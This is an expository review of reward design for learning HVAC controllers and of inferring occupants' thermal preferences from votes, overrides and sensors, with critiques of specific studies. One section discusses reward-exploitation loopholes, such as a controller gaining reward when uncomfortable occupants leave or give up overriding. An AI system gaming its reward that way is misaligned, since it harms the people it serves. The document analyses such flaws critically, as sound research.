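A manager who widens a building's temperature band still has to decide where in the band to keep the rooms. With a learning controller, the reward determines this. Designers usually base the comfort part of the reward on the number of degrees outside a band, the distance from a target temperature, or an index such as PMV or PPD, and add a weighted penalty for energy use.

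On a cold day when each extra degree of warmth takes the same amount of energy, a controller that maximises its reward will settle at these temperatures:

| Comfort penalty | If comfort has a high weight | If comfort has a low weight |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees outside 20 to 26 °C | 20 °C | Heating off |
| Degrees from a target of 22 °C | 22 °C | Heating off |
| PPD, with neutral at 22 °C | Slightly below 22 °C | Further below, and eventually heating off |

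The first two penalties grow by the same amount with every degree, so the energy saved outweighs the penalty at every degree or at none. PPD is nearly flat around neutral and steeper further out, so the controller lets the temperature drift by a few tenths of a degree with almost no penalty. It stops where another degree would add more to the penalty than the energy saved would offset.

### Settling at the edge of the band

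In hot weather, 26 °C is the temperature in the band that takes the least energy to maintain. A controller with the usual band will therefore tend to keep a building near 20 °C in January and near 26 °C in July, even if everyone in it would prefer 23 °C.

The July temperature may be fine, since Fanger's diagrams give an ideal of 26.5 °C for someone sitting in light summer clothes. The January temperature is worse. At 20 °C, a typist in 1 clo has a PMV of about −0.4, but someone sitting still in the same clothes has a PMV of about −0.9, which corresponds to a PPD of just over 20%.

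Gao, Li and Wen (2019), in *Energy-Efficient Thermal Comfort Control in Smart Buildings via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour when the reward used a comfort score instead of a temperature. They simulated a laboratory in Singapore with 30 occupants and applied no comfort penalty while the predicted vote stayed within a chosen distance of neutral. Whatever distance they chose, the average predicted vote ended up near the warm end of that range.

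They present this as evidence of precise control, and it is. But the predicted votes came from a neural network trained on field surveys, which was typically off by just over one scale point when predicting an individual vote. Much of that error reflects differences between people. Even so, the controller was holding the room to within a fraction of a point on the comfort scale, and its comfort model could not predict votes that precisely.

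Running at the edge of the permitted range is sensible when nothing in the room has a preference. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, tested RL in a simulated data centre with a permitted range of 18 to 27 °C. In a hot climate, the agent with the best reward ran close to 27 °C and never went above it by 0.7 °C or more. Servers work as well at 26 °C as at 22 °C, so a penalty that is flat within the range suits them. For people, the same penalty is a wrong proxy at any weight, because it treats what they will tolerate as what they want.

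### What is a degree worth?

PPD at least distinguishes between temperatures inside the band. For a typist in winter clothes, PMV changes by roughly 0.2 per °C, so near neutral

$$\text{PPD} \approx 5 + 0.8\,d^2$$

where $d$ is the number of degrees below neutral. If the reward treats the energy saved by one degree as equal to $e$ percentage points of PPD, the controller stops at $d = e/1.6$. With $e = 1$ the room is 0.6 °C below neutral. With $e = 4$ it is 2.5 °C below, where PPD is 10%, the limit for ISO's category B.

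The second of these rewards has a flaw in very cold weather. PPD can't exceed 100%, so once the formula predicts that everyone is dissatisfied, further cooling adds nothing to the penalty. If the neutral temperature is 22 °C and the outdoor temperature is $T_{\text{out}}$, the penalty for keeping the room at 19.5 °C is $4 \times (19.5 - T_{\text{out}}) + 10$ points. The penalty for turning the heating off is at most 100. When it is colder than about −3 °C outside, the controller therefore gets a higher reward by turning the heating off. It could pass a 10% PPD test all through a mild winter and still turn the heating off in the first hard frost.

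Real rooms also get heat from people and equipment, which makes this less likely, and engineers can set a minimum temperature for the controller. A penalty measured in degrees avoids this flaw because it keeps growing as the room gets colder.

The choice of weight is partly about money. In *Designing a generalised reward for Building Energy Management Reinforcement Learning agents*, Mulero Martínez, Arregi Goikolea and colleagues interpret the weight as the price a user is willing to pay for comfort, which depends on things like household income and concern for the environment. They suggest measuring energy costs as a fraction of a country's GDP per person, so that the same reward could work in rich and poor countries. In *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) vary the weight with the outdoor temperature,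 and their results in simulation were comparable to those of model predictive control.

Correcting a bad weight sometimes takes little extra energy. When Manjavacas and colleagues raised comfort's share of the reward weight from 25% to 50% in a simulated office, the time outside the comfort range fell sharply. Further increases helped less. The improvement took hardly any extra energy in a cool climate. In a hot climate, a weight of 100% did no better than 75%, apparently because the agent had reached the limit of what it could physically do.

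The weight doesn't settle everything, however. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* compares PPO and SAC, two standard RL methods, in a simulation of eight zones in Morocco. Both used the formula with the 20 to 26 °C band:

| Controller | Energy per year | Time with any zone outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 8,330 kWh | 46.6% |
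| PPO | 8,126 kWh | 15.4% |
| SAC | 6,034 kWh | 37.8% |

SAC cut energy use by 28%, but it let temperatures go outside the band. Its worst zone accumulated 10,713 degree-hours outside the limits in a year. There were about 3,300 hours when at least one zone was outside, so the worst zone can't have been outside for longer than that, and it must have averaged at least 3.2 °C beyond the limit while it was.

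That zone was also the most crowded, with up to eight people in 16 square metres. According to the study, SAC failed to account for how quickly so many people would heat the room. The reward penalised this failure too little, because it adds up degrees by zone and ignores how many people are in each one. Eight people in the hot room counted for no more than three people in another. Weighting each zone by its number of occupants would fix this flaw in the proxy.

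The time outside the band is easier to attribute to the reward weights. When the researchers retrained PPO with 99% of the weight on comfort, every zone stayed between 20 and 26 °C all year. They also calculated a mathematical safety certificate for this version, using sensitivities estimated from simulation data. It covers only the temperature limits, so a home that stayed at 20 °C all winter would pass.

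### A winter in an Indiana house

Mulayim and colleagues ran RL and MPC for about a month each in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The detached 1920s house had a heat pump and electric backup heating. The occupants asked for 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day, an average of 19.5 °C. The researchers compared these periods with days when neither controller adjusted the thermostat.

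Both controllers had a cost for energy, for peak power and for each degree away from the requested temperature. RL used a fixed cost per degree, or comfort weight, of $3 per hour. Every 12 hours, MPC searched for the lowest comfort weight that it predicted would keep average PPD below 10%, then raised that weight by 10% for the day or cut it by 80% for the night.

| | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | RL |
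|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Average PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Energy saved, at the same outdoor temperature | | 18% (4 to 31%) | 21% (3 to 38%) |
| Energy saved, at the same difference between indoors and outdoors | | 11% (7 to 15%) | 8% (4 to 12%) |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.) MPC's average PPD was just inside the 10% limit. This looks like another case of settling close to the limit, since MPC was searching for the smallest comfort weight that would pass. However, because of the day and night adjustments, such a close match is partly luck.

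The first estimate of savings includes energy saved by letting the house get colder. The second excludes it and counts only the gains from running the equipment more efficiently. The second estimate is about three-fifths lower than the first for RL and about two-fifths lower for MPC, so the occupants could have had most of RL's saving without any machine learning, by turning the thermostat down. RL saves more on the first measure and MPC saves more on the second, but neither difference is statistically significant.

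The comfort weight probably does not explain why RL kept the house so cold on a very cold day, although Mulayim and colleagues attribute the behaviour to it. With the ordinary thermostat, each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors took about 5.1 kWh a day, which costs 76 cents at the reward's price of $0.15 per kWh. The penalty for being one degree too cold all day is $72. Even allowing for peak power, a controller that maximised this reward would have kept the house close to the requested temperature.

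RL planned with a simpler internal cost function rather than with that reward directly. It first learned this function by imitating the old thermostat, then adjusted it, usually once a day, to earn more reward. The internal weight on temperature was close to zero when the trial began, rose quickly on the first day, and was still changing when the trial ended a month later. The internal penalty on backup heating stayed high, which may explain why RL let the house cool on the coldest days. Because the reward itself favoured comfort, much of the problem was probably incomplete learning.

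The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the RL month. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become cold and the RL controller was still adjusting. The other two came in mid-February, when the thermostat setting and the measured temperature were both 18 °C, as the occupants had asked for at that time.

Raising the comfort weight would not have prevented those two reports, because the indoor temperature already matched the requested one. The target was wrong. A schedule records what people expected to want, which may differ from what they want on a particular night. The walls may also have been cold, since it was −11 °C outside on one of the two occasions. PMV takes surface temperature as an input, but the trial's PPD calculation varied only indoor temperature.

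Three reports from one household are weak evidence, and the absence of a report doesn't prove that people were comfortable. Mulayim and colleagues give no count of reports for the MPC month. MPC also ran two years before RL, so the household's habits may have changed.

### PMV calculated from the weather

*PIRS* puts PMV into the reward itself. Its comfort term is

$$r_{\text{comfort}} = 1 - \frac{|\text{PMV}|}{3}$$

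which is 1 at neutral and 0 at hot or cold. Comfort has a weight of 0.2, energy 0.6, and a term for the electricity grid 0.2. The researchers trained controllers for five simulated homes on CityLearn, a platform for testing energy control, and compared PMV with simpler comfort terms.

*PIRS* calculated PMV from the outdoor temperature because its dataset did not include indoor temperature. On a freezing day, the formula would therefore score a home at 21 °C as if its occupants were sitting outside in office clothes. *PIRS* acknowledges this limitation but argues that the comparison is still fair because the same substitution applied to every trained controller.

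The controllers could not affect the comfort term, because it depended only on the weather, clothing set by the month, and constant values for activity and air speed. The term varied with the seasons but was the same for every strategy, so only the energy and grid terms determined which strategy was best.

Indoor temperature readings alone would probably not have solved the problem, because the controllers seem to have had no heating or cooling to adjust. The dataset comes from a 2022 competition in which participants controlled the charging and discharging of batteries, according to *The CityLearn Challenge 2022*, a page from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that hosted the competition. VanK pointed out in *Actions in the schema.json file*, a question on the competition's forum, that the settings for the same phase switched off the actions for heating, cooling and hot-water storage,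 and that the heating and cooling loads in the data were all zero.

The platform's history helps explain the mistake. The original version overrode controllers whenever necessary to guarantee that each building got the heating and cooling it needed (*CityLearn*, 2020). Version 2 can let controllers change the power of the heating and cooling equipment, and it predicts the effect on indoor temperature (*Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings*, 2024). *PIRS* used version 2 with the older dataset, which has only batteries to control.

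Their results, relative to a controller with simple rules, were as follows. Lower is better, and ramping measures how abruptly electricity demand changes.

| Comfort term | Weights (energy, comfort, grid) | Cost | Ramping | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a setpoint range | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.55 | 0.96 |
| None | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1.35 | 2.36 | 1.46 |
| Distance from 21 °C | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.47 | 1.49 |
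| PMV | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.78 | 1.06 |

*PIRS* attributes the PMV reward's advantage over the second and third rewards to PMV's physics. But the second reward gives the grid no weight, and the third gives it less than the PMV reward does. The first reward, which has the same weights as the PMV reward but no physics, did better than it on every measure. The grid term is therefore a likelier explanation, although the third reward's small grid weight doesn't seem to have helped it.

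The first and last rewards should have the same best strategy, since the controller doesn't affect either comfort term. Yet their ramping scores differ by about three times the spread between repeated runs. The difference probably arose during learning. A reward that swings with the weather makes it harder for a program to learn how its own actions affect the reward, and these programs trained for less than six simulated years. All of them cost more to run than the simple rules, and only the one trained with the first reward did better than the rules on any measure, with a daily peak 4% lower.

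Manjavacas and colleagues also found that no RL agent in their office simulation earned as much reward as a controller that just changed its temperature settings twice a year. The best agent adapted poorly to the different summer comfort range and at times let the building get as much as 2.4 °C too cold.

### Scoring a controller with its own reward

Most studies of learning controllers test comfort with the same index they used as the reward, so they would miss any error in the index. Similarly, if a thermostat reads 2 °C too high, a controller that uses it to hold a room at 22 °C will hold it at 20 °C, and an engineer who checks the room with the same thermostat won't notice.

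*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, a recent example, uses PPD both in the controller's reward and as the measure of comfort in its results. In a simulation of a Chinese office, the new controller had an average PPD of 7.1%, compared with 9.9% for the best alternative, and it used less energy than any of the alternatives. These results are good evidence that the researchers achieved their goal of building a better learning method.

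These results are much weaker as evidence about comfort. The calculation fixes clothing at 0.63 clo, humidity at 40% and air speed at 0.15 metres per second, and assumes that the walls are as warm as the air. The average distance of PMV from neutral was 0.10 lower than with the same rival controller, less than half the effect that Rupp and colleagues calculated for an ordinary office chair. If people in August were wearing 0.5 clo, their ideal temperature would be about 0.8 °C higher than the controller assumed, but the reported PPD would still be 7.1%.

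The Moroccan study has the same problem, since it measures discomfort as time outside the band used in its reward. Wang and colleagues describe two earlier RL controllers whose rewards came from the performance indicators of BOPTEST, a standard set of simulated buildings, and then compare controllers on that benchmark. Their own objection to such rewards is that the indicators depend on details of each test building, such as the number and size of its zones, so the rewards may not transfer to real buildings.

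The Indiana trial partly avoids this circularity. RL's reward did not include PPD, so its PPD of 13.5% is a separate check. MPC's comfort weight was chosen using PPD, so the PPD comparison is biased towards MPC. The discomfort reports are the trial's only comfort evidence that didn't come from a formula, and they revealed a problem with the 18 °C target that measuring distance from the target could not.

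Trials like this are rare. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier RL experiments in residential buildings, totaling 43 days, and their summary of the findings mostly covers energy and cost. Mulero Martínez and colleagues describe an office project in which Zhang and colleagues trained a heating controller in simulation, using preferences occupants had entered in a phone app, and then ran it in a real building. The result they cite is lower heating demand, which doesn't show whether the occupants were more comfortable. A better test would collect comfort votes under the old and new controllers without telling people which one was running.

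### Has a controller exploited its comfort score?

None of these experiments contains a clear case of a controller exploiting its reward, meaning that it gets a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, for example by cooling the sensor instead of the room.

Settling at 20 °C comes closest to exploiting the reward, but a designer who sets the comfort penalty to zero from 20 to 26 °C has chosen to treat all of those temperatures as equally good. The zone that overheated under SAC in Morocco lost reward on comfort and gained it on energy, as the formula allowed. In the Indiana house, the thermostat often stopped the heating too early because its sensor was in a different place from the one the controllers used. This misled RL about the effects of its actions, but there is no sign that RL learned to exploit it.

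This is not very reassuring, because some of the controllers were poor optimisers, and one that gets less reward than changing the settings twice a year is unlikely to find a clever loophole. The simulations would also be bad at revealing a loophole, because they usually calculate the reward and the comfort result from the same simulated temperatures.

The reward in the Chinese office study has a loophole that a stronger controller could find in a real building. Its comfort penalty is the average PPD of the people present, and it is zero when the building is empty. PPD is never below 5%, so an empty office scores better than a full one in which everybody is comfortable. This does no harm in a simulation where people come and go regardless of the temperature. In a real office, people who are too cold may go home or work in a café, and a controller could learn that its reward is higher after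 they leave. Basing the penalty on the number of people expected in the building, instead of the number still there, would remove that incentive.

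## Can preferences be learned from thermostat use and votes?

The controllers in the Indiana house and the Chinese office maximised scores that researchers had written in advance. A controller could instead learn preferences from what people do. If someone turns up the heating whenever the house is at 19 °C, they probably want it warmer, even if PMV predicts that they are comfortable.

This approach is generally called *inverse reinforcement learning* (inverse RL). It looks for a reward that would explain given behaviour, whereas ordinary RL looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats inverse RL as a way of finding out what people prefer.

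The inference needs a model of how people choose. If the model assumes that people always pick the best option, it cannot explain even one slip. A common alternative, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that people choose better options more often:

$$P(T) = \frac{e^{\beta R(T)}}{\sum_{T'} e^{\beta R(T')}}$$

Here $R(T)$ is the reward a person gets from setting the thermostat to $T$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose what is better for them. With $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. Suppose Ana's thermostat at home has two evening settings, 20 °C and 22 °C, and she picks 22 °C on eight evenings out of ten. The odds are 4 to 1, so

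$$R(22) - R(20) = \frac{\ln 4}{\beta} \approx \frac{1.39}{\beta}$$

Ana seems to prefer 22 °C, but her choices don't show how strongly. She could have a strong preference and be careless with the thermostat, or have a weak preference and be careful. A controller that weighs her comfort against energy use needs to account for the strength of her preference. To measure it, a researcher would have to see how her choices change with something of known value, such as the price of heating.

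Occasional slips are a minor problem, but mistakes that the model doesn't allow for are much worse. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that their method could recover preferences accurately even from someone who didn't act in the best way to satisfy them.

### When the model of the person is wrong

*Inverse optimisation*, a close relative of inverse RL, provides an example with real thermostats in mind. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) models someone choosing an air-conditioning setpoint $x$ when it is $u$ degrees outside, both in °F. The person minimises

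$$(x - u - a)^2 + w\,(x - 76)^2$$

The first term reflects the assumption that their ideal temperature is a fixed amount $a$ above the outdoor temperature (or below it, if $a$ is negative). The second pulls their choice towards 76 °F (24 °C), a setpoint that saves energy, and $w$ is how much they care about saving it. Minimising the sum gives $x = (u + a + 76w)/(1 + w)$.

A woman who likes about 73 °F in any weather might set 73 °F when it is 80 °F outside and 74 °F when it is 90 °F. The formula fits both choices exactly with $w = 9$ and $a = -34$. But these values imply that her ideal temperature on the 80 °F day is 46 °F (8 °C), and that she settles for 73 °F only because she cares so much about saving energy. If solar panels made her electricity free, a controller using this inferred reward would cool her house as far as its limits allowed.

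The error comes from the formula's assumption that the ideal temperature rises by a full degree for each degree outdoors. In ASHRAE's adaptive method, it rises by about a third of a degree. The model can explain her steady setpoint only by attributing to her an enormous concern for energy. Its predictions match her past behaviour perfectly, so checking them against that behaviour would not reveal the error.

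People also plan badly. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their rewards. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. Some biases made the inference easier when the researchers modelled them correctly. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. The Boltzmann model infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. Similarly, someone who turns off the heating on the way to work without thinking about the evening may appear to like coming home to a cold house.

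Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models. In a later mathematical analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that a very mild error in such a model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

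For example, suppose Ana's thermostat gets a third setting, 28 °C, which she never wants but her nephew sometimes presses. If the share of evenings at 28 °C rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the inferred reward for 28 °C rises by about $2.3/\beta$. That is more than the difference in inferred reward between 20 and 22 °C, even though the setting changed on fewer than 1% of evenings.

The model can also be wrong about which options people had, a problem examined in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). The wall thermostats in the university building that Balaji and colleagues studied had a slider designed to move the setpoint by only 1 °F (0.6 °C) either way. An observer who thought the occupants could choose any temperature would conclude they all wanted almost the same one.

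Finally, people's choices change as they learn. Someone who has just moved house doesn't yet know which setting makes the bedroom comfortable, so their first choices partly reflect ignorance. Most inverse RL methods assume that behaviour doesn't change over time. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that, in some small examples, watching someone learn can reveal more about their preferences than watching someone who merely makes random errors. But the observer has to model the learning, and the paper also found evidence that the wrong model leads to poor inferences.

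### What a thermostat change means

Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, analysed data that the owners of 27,764 ecobee smart thermostats had agreed to share. They focused on about 1,400 homes with one occupant, and on manual changes made within two hours of the previous setpoint change while motion sensors suggested that someone was home. They treated each change as a correction and its size as a measure of how uncomfortable the person had been.

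Half of the 2 °F (1.1 °C) corrections came within about 30 minutes, and half of the 8 °F (4.4 °C) corrections within about 15. The results for all the homes were similar. Kane and Sharma conclude that people act faster when they are more uncomfortable, which is plausible. But these times cover only the corrections people made and leave out everyone who put up with the temperature, so the data don't show, as Kane and Sharma also write, that half of occupants will correct a setpoint that makes them 2 °F too warm or cool within about 30 minutes.

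The speed of these changes is also a reason to doubt that they measure discomfort directly. Few houses warm or cool by 4.4 °C in 15 minutes, so people who made the large corrections had probably not felt a change of that size. About a quarter of all corrections came within ten minutes. Kane and Sharma suggest that the people who made them had heard or seen the thermostat change, or knew its schedule.

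In more than half of the manual changes, households were correcting a setting they had chosen earlier. Kane and Sharma assumed that people at home change the thermostat for comfort, but only 57 to 58% of the changes increased energy use. The rest could have come from people who were too warm in winter or too cold in summer, but also from people who were saving money or going to bed.

Some people think a thermostat works like a valve, so that a higher setting heats the room faster. Most home thermostats just switch the heating on until the room reaches the setpoint. In research published in 1986 and cited by Kane and Sharma, Willett Kempton estimated that about 30% of people held the valve theory. Suppose Ana holds it, and she comes home to a room at 18 °C and wants 21 °C. She might set the thermostat to 26 °C, then turn it down to 21 °C once she is warm. A program that averaged her two settings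 would estimate her preferred temperature as 23.5 °C. Giving more weight to settings that people leave alone for hours would help, unless she forgets to turn the thermostat down.

Kane and Sharma looked for this pattern in the ecobee data. After a first manual change, about 20% of users typically made more than one further change, 52% made exactly one and 28% made none within the hour. They consider this close to Kempton's figure. The comparison depends on their classifying the 52% as people who understand thermostats but misjudge what will be comfortable. That classification may be right, but thermostat data alone can't confirm it.

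For *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) sent short phone surveys to the adults in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts. The surveys, sent either at random times or just after a thermostat change, asked what people had done in the past hour, such as changing clothes or opening a window, and why. Of the 220 answers that gave a reason, 118 mentioned being too hot or too cold, and 47% included at least one reason other than thermal comfort. One person gave only the word "Wife" as a reason, and others had acted because it was getting dark, because they were waking up or because they wanted to hear a Zoom call.

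The reasons covered every kind of action, so they don't show that nearly half of thermostat changes have nothing to do with comfort. Motives other than comfort were much less common in surveys that followed a thermostat change, so thermostat use is probably a better guide to comfort than the use of window blinds. Only one answer mentioned money, perhaps because the households had volunteered and the surveys took place in autumn, when heating and cooling cost little.

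Users of learning thermostats notice the problem of motives too. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people about the Nest thermostat, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. Participants liked it overall but found its learning features less useful than they had expected, partly because it couldn't infer the intent behind their actions. Some developed workarounds, which add to the difficulty because the thermostat then learns from actions meant to influence it.

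Alan, Shann and colleagues gave 30 British households smart thermostats that took account of their heating preferences and changing electricity prices. The households came to understand and use the devices in different ways, so the same setting could mean different things in two homes.

### What silence means

People rarely touch the thermostat. In the building Balaji and colleagues studied, 81% of the office zones had fewer than five interactions a month. A learning system has to interpret this inactivity, and the easiest interpretation is that everyone is comfortable. Facilities Dive reports that very few people turned off an AI controller that Schneider, a building-technology company, was testing in Canadian offices. A Schneider representative took this to mean that people weren't noticing a problem.

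A record of thermostat changes would have missed the discomfort of three people Balaji and colleagues interviewed. One said of the wall thermostat, "I never thought it ever did anything", and explained that on cold days the office just stayed cold. Another was freezing and didn't know where the thermostat was. A third had taped a folder to the ceiling to block the cold air.

An untouched thermostat is stronger evidence of comfort when uncomfortable people adjust it more often. Suppose a system initially assigns a 50% probability to an occupant being comfortable, and comfortable people leave the thermostat alone on 98% of days. If uncomfortable people leave it alone on only 20% of days, an untouched thermostat raises the probability of comfort to 83%. If they have mostly given up and leave it alone on 80% of days, the probability rises to 55%.

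People also respond to discomfort without changing the thermostat. In a study by Pathak and colleagues, participants reported adjusting portable heaters in surveys sent at random times, but never in surveys that followed a thermostat change. This suggests that people adjust one or the other. A system that uses only thermostat data would therefore misclassify someone who is cold and turns on a heater under the desk as satisfied.

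The third possibility is that nobody is there. Motion sensors are a poor way to check because they miss people who sit still. Kane and Sharma cite research in which they detected people only 33% of the time they were present, with false detections 3% of the time. Kane and Sharma therefore counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between detections as occupied.

Treating silence as comfort also creates a bad incentive for a learning controller. If its reward goes up when people stop overriding it, it can increase that reward by making them comfortable or by ignoring their overrides until they give up.

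### Offices that adjusted to votes

Voting avoids some of these problems because people can say what they want. Erickson and colleagues tested a system called Thermovote in a university building, where occupants voted on how they felt using the seven-point scale. The system used their votes to correct PMV and changed the temperature settings automatically. According to a summary by Balaji and colleagues, the share of satisfied users rose from 25% to 100% over five months, while energy use fell by 10%.

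This is the most impressive comfort result for any of these systems, but only a quarter of people were satisfied to begin with, so there was a lot of room to improve. It also took a lot of voting, with the software prompting people every ten minutes. Occupants who know that a system is acting on their answers may be more satisfied partly because they feel listened to.

Balaji and colleagues' own system, Genie, gave people a web page where they could see the temperature in their office, move the setpoint by up to 3 °F (1.7 °C) either way and send comments. Users chose the settings themselves, and Genie didn't learn their preferences. Over 21 months, 220 people registered. In a survey at the end, the average comfort rating was 4.2 out of 5 with Genie and 2.9 with the wall thermostat. Only 32 people answered, and they rated the old thermostat from memory. Energy use didn't differ significantly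 between zones with and without Genie.

The users' comments would have been poor training data for a comfort model. Only 106 of the 220 people sent any, and 36 of those sent just one. They mostly wrote when they were very uncomfortable, often because something was broken. One person reported that the office was at 64 °F (18 °C) with the thermostat set to 73 °F (23 °C). A program that treated every complaint as a preference would have kept raising the setpoint in a room whose heating didn't work. The comments did help the building manager find stuck dampers, dead sensors and thermostats blocked by computers.

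Some of the wall thermostats also changed their own settings in the middle of the night, and one recorded an impossible jump of 12 °F (6.7 °C). Balaji and colleagues found these errors by looking through the data, but a learning program might have treated them as the preferences of someone working late.

The interface affected people's choices too. Setpoint changes had a standard deviation of 2.0 °F with Genie, which displayed the temperature, and 3.5 °F on the wall thermostats, which had an unlabelled slider. The building manager had widened the range of many sliders after complaints. If people make bigger changes when they can't see the temperature they are setting, a program that infers preferences from those changes will partly mistake the slider's effects for preferences.

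The commercial app Comfy learned from its users' votes. *Control for the People*, which Baker and Hoyt wrote while both worked for the company behind the app, describes its three buttons, "Warm My Space", "Cool My Space" and "I Am Comfy". Pressing one of the first two brought about ten minutes of warm or cool air. The software also used the votes to adjust the zone's setpoints for the time of day when they were cast.

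The burst of air gives people an immediate reason to vote, which a survey doesn't, but it also makes the votes harder to interpret. Conference rooms received many more requests for cooling than for warming, and Baker and Hoyt suggest that people there may have wanted fresh air. The same request could also come from someone who enjoyed the breeze or who had a steady preference for a cooler room.

Across 16 sites, users asked for cooling at an average of 74 °F (23.3 °C) and for warming at an average of 71.3 °F (21.8 °C). But about 10% of users asked for cooling at an average below 69 °F (20.6 °C), and almost 10% asked for warming at an average above 74 °F. Baker and Hoyt attribute some of these requests to sunlight, clothing or badly placed thermostats. Votes have an advantage over PMV here, because a vote from someone in direct sunlight can get the room cooled without anyone measuring the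 sunlight.

Where nobody voted, Comfy gradually widened the temperature range to save energy. This makes sense for an empty conference room, but someone who has given up on the app would get less and less heating. Only about 20% of users pressed a button every week. Balaji and colleagues cite a case study by the company that reported energy savings of 22%, which came from this widening.

### Learning from overrides

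A field study in an academic building in Ottawa relied on thermostat overrides instead of votes. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes the study, which the company's president co-wrote. The system made small changes to the setpoint in each zone and checked whether anyone changed them back. It used a *multi-armed bandit*, a method that tries several options and gradually favours those that work best. An option counted as a success if it lowered energy use without an override, and as a failure if somebody overrode it.

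In one zone, where people accepted slightly lower winter temperatures, the system cut energy use by up to 12.7%. In another, people preferred a warmer room and the system kept it warmer. Adjusting to each zone is an advantage over using a single setpoint for the whole building, and people kept control of their thermostats throughout.

But the selected temperature is the cheapest one that people don't bother to change, which may not be the one they like best. Controllers with a fixed comfort band also settle at its edge because that is cheapest, but here the edge depends on the occupants' patience. Without surveys, nobody can tell whether the first zone's occupants preferred cooler air or were more tolerant, though BrainBox AI presents the absence of surveys as an advantage.

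*Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort* (Korkusuz, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested a similar idea in simulation. Every 15 minutes, a simulated office worker could complain by touching the thermostat, with a probability that rose as PMV moved away from zero. The controller received a reward of −1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise. A second controller, trained for comparison, received the reward $-|\text{PMV}|$. Both trained for one simulated year, and a further test used a worker who never complained when PMV was zero.

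| Reward | Temperature the controller chose | PMV stayed within |
|---|---|---|
| PMV | about 21 °C | 0.2 of neutral |
| Complaints | about 25 °C | 0.6 of neutral |
| Complaints, none at neutral | about 28 °C | 1.0 of neutral |

Korkusuz may be too generous in concluding that the second controller captured a rough estimate of the worker's preference. The controllers could choose any setpoint from 18 to 36 °C, and before training their choices centred on 27 °C, the middle of this range. Training with the PMV reward moved the setpoint 6 °C, to the right answer. Training with complaints moved it 2 °C in the right direction in one case and 1 °C in the wrong direction in the other.

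The complaints contained very little information. With the settings for the second controller, the worker complained about 2.6 times a day at neutral and 3.1 times a day at a PMV of 0.6. Because complaints were random, it would take about three months at each temperature to tell those rates apart with reasonable confidence. The complaints also didn't show whether the worker was too hot or too cold, whereas real overrides do. Liang, de Nijs and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, give their controller a record of whether people turned the air conditioning on or off, but they too tested it only in simulation.

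The Delft experiment also treats PMV as the truth. It used PMV both to generate the complaints and to score the results, so the PMV reward was bound to have an advantage. The comparison shows how much worse a controller performs when it has to infer PMV from occasional complaints. It can't show whether learning from people would correct PMV's errors, which is the main reason to try it. Korkusuz's formula can represent someone who prefers to feel warm, but Korkusuz kept the preference at zero because the comparison with the PMV reward would otherwise have made no sense.

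### Votes, overrides and body sensors

A personal comfort model can learn from any of three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it misses | Who takes part | What each person must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | People who don't answer, and how much they would give up for comfort | Mostly people who are uncomfortable, unless someone prompts the others | From a handful of answers to more than 1,000 |
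| Overrides | Motives, misunderstandings and discomfort that people deal with in other ways | People who can reach the thermostat and think it works | No extra effort, but possibly months of use |
| Body sensors | Whether the person likes what their body is feeling | People willing to wear a device | Days or weeks of wear, plus votes to train the model |

Even body sensors, which seem the most objective, have to be paired with votes, because they can detect that someone's fingers are cold but not whether the person minds. They also demand a lot of people, who wore them nearly all day for weeks in the earlier study. Liang and colleagues add that the sensors and models can be expensive, and that maintaining them often takes some expertise. The main advantage of sensors is that they produce data continuously, so a trained model might detect a change before the person reaches for the thermostat.

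The number of votes a system needs depends heavily on how it asks for them. *Development of a Bayesian based adaptive optimisation algorithm for the thermostat settings* used about 19 months of complaints and measurements from an open-plan office. In *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints*, Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019) instead choose each question for the information its answer is likely to give. They assume that a person has one best temperature and likes a room less the further it is from that temperature. If Ana wants to be warmer at 22 °C, her best temperature must be above 22 °C, so the system doesn't need to ask her about 20 °C.

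Ideally, four answers are enough to narrow her best temperature from a range of 18 to 26 °C to a range of half a degree, because each answer given at the middle of the remaining range halves it. Real answers are less consistent, and her preference may change by next summer, so four is a lower limit. The room also has to stay at each temperature long enough for her to judge it. Still, the calculation suggests that there are other ways to build a personal model than asking people six times a day for six months, as one of the earlier studies did.

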